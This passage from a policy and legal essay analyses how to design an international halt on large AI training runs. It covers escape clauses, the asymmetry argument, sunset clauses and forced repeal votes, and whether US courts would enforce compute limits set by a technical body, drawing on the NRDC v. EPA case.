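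Suppose, as a simplified example, that a country gains 5 units in every ordinary year that an agreement holds. In one year out of ten, on average, there is a crisis in which the country would lose 100 units by obeying the rules. If any violation ends the agreement, the country will break it in the first crisis, because it can expect to gain only about 45 units before the next one. The chance of getting through 20 years without a crisis is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. On average, the agreement holds for just under 8 of the 20 years.

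If the country can instead suspend the rules for a crisis year by paying the other members 3 units, it will pay and then return to the agreement, so it obeys the rules in 18 of the 20 years on average. It also gains about 84 units over the period instead of 40, which gives it more reason to join. A fee of 1 would be too low if the country could gain 2 units by suspending the rules in an ordinary year, because it would then suspend them every year. A fee of 100 would be too high, and the country would break the agreement as before.

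A halt differs from a trade agreement because a large data centre could finish a banned training run within days of a suspension, and the damage could be lasting. An escape clause that covered large training runs would therefore defeat the purpose of the halt. A narrower clause could safely cover other burdens, such as the deadline for moving chip clusters or a poor country's share of inspection costs. The MIRI draft also lets its technical body approve exceptions, even above the main limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

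A country can face consequences for leaving a treaty even when it has a legal right to leave. Schmidt found that after a country withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. His case study is France's exit from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. The prospect of losing future agreements may deter a government from leaving casually, but probably not one that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

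### The asymmetry argument

Supporters of a strong halt answer most of these objections by arguing that a country can still lift a halt it has kept too long, but may never get another chance if it lifts one too early. They conclude that the law should favour keeping the halt when in doubt. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend preparing for a long pause that leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

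The argument is strong where the harm would be permanent, as with extinction or a dangerous model that thousands of people have already copied. But delay also causes permanent harm, because people die waiting for treatments. About 60 million people die each year. It would be very generous to the critics to assume that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths. Even then, with about 8 billion people alive, an extra year of halt would prevent more deaths than it would lead to if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller.

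The first few years of a halt might well achieve that, since researchers have so much left to learn, but the thirtieth year might not, especially if safety research had stalled. The asymmetry is therefore likely to weaken over time, and legal barriers to ending the halt that made sense at the start could become too strict.

Waiting can also make the eventual outcome worse. If chips and training methods kept improving during a halt that later collapsed, developers could then advance faster than they could have when it began. Meanwhile, the least cautious government might acquire the technology through a secret project. The MIRI draft tries to prevent both outcomes by controlling chips and research, so this objection is strongest against a halt that limits only training.

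The asymmetry argument also assumes that someone will be able to lift the halt when the evidence changes. That ability is what makes a mistaken halt tolerable, and a law that makes lifting the halt nearly impossible removes it. The argument therefore supports making a halt hard to end, but not impossible. It also supports a lower bar for small increases in the limit. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 operations and testing the results is much easier to undo than removing the limit, though even a small increase could go wrong if training methods had improved.

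### Designs that try to satisfy both sides

| Design | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that are easy to tighten and hard to loosen | The limit stays the same | A fixed limit weakens as training methods improve |
| Release after safety tests | The halt continues | Someone has to judge the tests |
| Sunset clause, requiring periodic reauthorisation | The halt ends | A minority can block renewal |
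| Guaranteed votes on ending the halt | The halt continues | A brief majority can end it |
| Limits updated by a technical body | The last limit stays in force | US courts may not enforce updates |

The MIRI draft makes tightening easier than loosening, but only briefly. The head of its technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Both the United States and China must agree to that approval, so either could block a permanent tightening. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, either government could weaken the halt considerably within a few years just by vetoing updates. A better rule would keep an emergency change in force until the council agreed to reverse it.

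Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop the technology. These conditions are sensible but vague. A government hostile to the halt could appoint experts who declared them met, and a few determined sceptics could deny that a consensus existed. Congress could require both a finding by an independent panel and a vote of its own. That would give legislators evidence to debate without letting the panel end the halt by itself.

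Sunset clauses come closest to what Jefferson wanted, and their record in the United States is mixed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004, and Congress has not restored it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states to get federal approval for new election rules, initially for five years. Congress renewed that requirement four times, most recently in 2006, when the Senate voted 98 to 0. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing the states, partly because Congress had renewed it without updating the decades-old data it relied on.

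A fixed expiry date also has the problem Madison described. Companies would prepare for the halt to end by buying land, power and permitted chips, then lobby against renewal to protect those investments.

A halt statute could give opponents regular chances to force a vote on repeal, instead of setting a date for the halt to expire. When Congress approved US membership of the World Trade Organization in 1994, it let members force a vote every five years on withdrawing that approval, under rules that prevent a filibuster. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Copying this procedure would answer much of Jefferson's complaint about repeal, because opponents could not be denied a vote, and the halt would continue unless they won. However, 41 senators could no longer block repeal with a filibuster. Congress could reduce the risk of repeal by requiring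 two successful votes with an election in between, although a later Congress could change the procedure.

### Who may update the limit

A technical body could keep the compute limit current, but American courts might not enforce its decisions. The main precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's members had agreed to end production of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, by 2005, but they could allow exceptions for critical uses. In 2004 they granted the United States an exception for 8,942 metric tons, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest was to come from existing stocks. They had also agreed that countries should allow new production only where stocks were insufficient.

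The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full 7,659 tons, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the agency to follow the protocol and therefore the decisions the protocol's members made under it.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the members' decisions were not "law" under the act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress might have handed lawmaking power to an international body or let diplomats amend a treaty without the Senate. They imagined a treaty to save fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and wrote that nobody would think American law had changed. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questions whether such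 decisions are only political commitments. A decision can bind a country internationally even if its own courts will not enforce it.

The court did let NRDC sue over a small increase in risk, which could help supporters of a halt. It did so because a statistical model suggested that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result of the rule. But nobody has a comparable model of the danger from one oversized training run.

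The ruling leaves Congress some room to tie domestic limits to later international decisions. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the ruling "precise and limited". The case concerned informal decisions, whereas the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol includes formal "adjustments". A halt statute could likewise define the compute limit as whatever the technical body formally adopts. The limit could then change quickly, but a company could challenge the statute on the constitutional grounds the court raised. Congress may also be unwilling to give up that much control. When it rewrote the rules on methyl bromide, it told the EPA to be no stricter than the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

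It would be safer to have the technical body recommend a new limit and an American agency adopt it. A private company calculates the figures for a telephone subsidy programme, and the Supreme Court upheld that programme in 2025 partly because a federal agency makes the final decision. But a hostile president could appoint an agency head who ignored every recommendation.

Congress could guard against that by writing a falling limit into the statute. A limit that fell by two thirds each year would keep pace with the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, even if the agency did nothing. But in a little over four years it would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 operations and begin to prohibit fairly modest research. The statute could let the agency lower the limit faster, as the EPA can speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, but require a vote in Congress to slow the decline.
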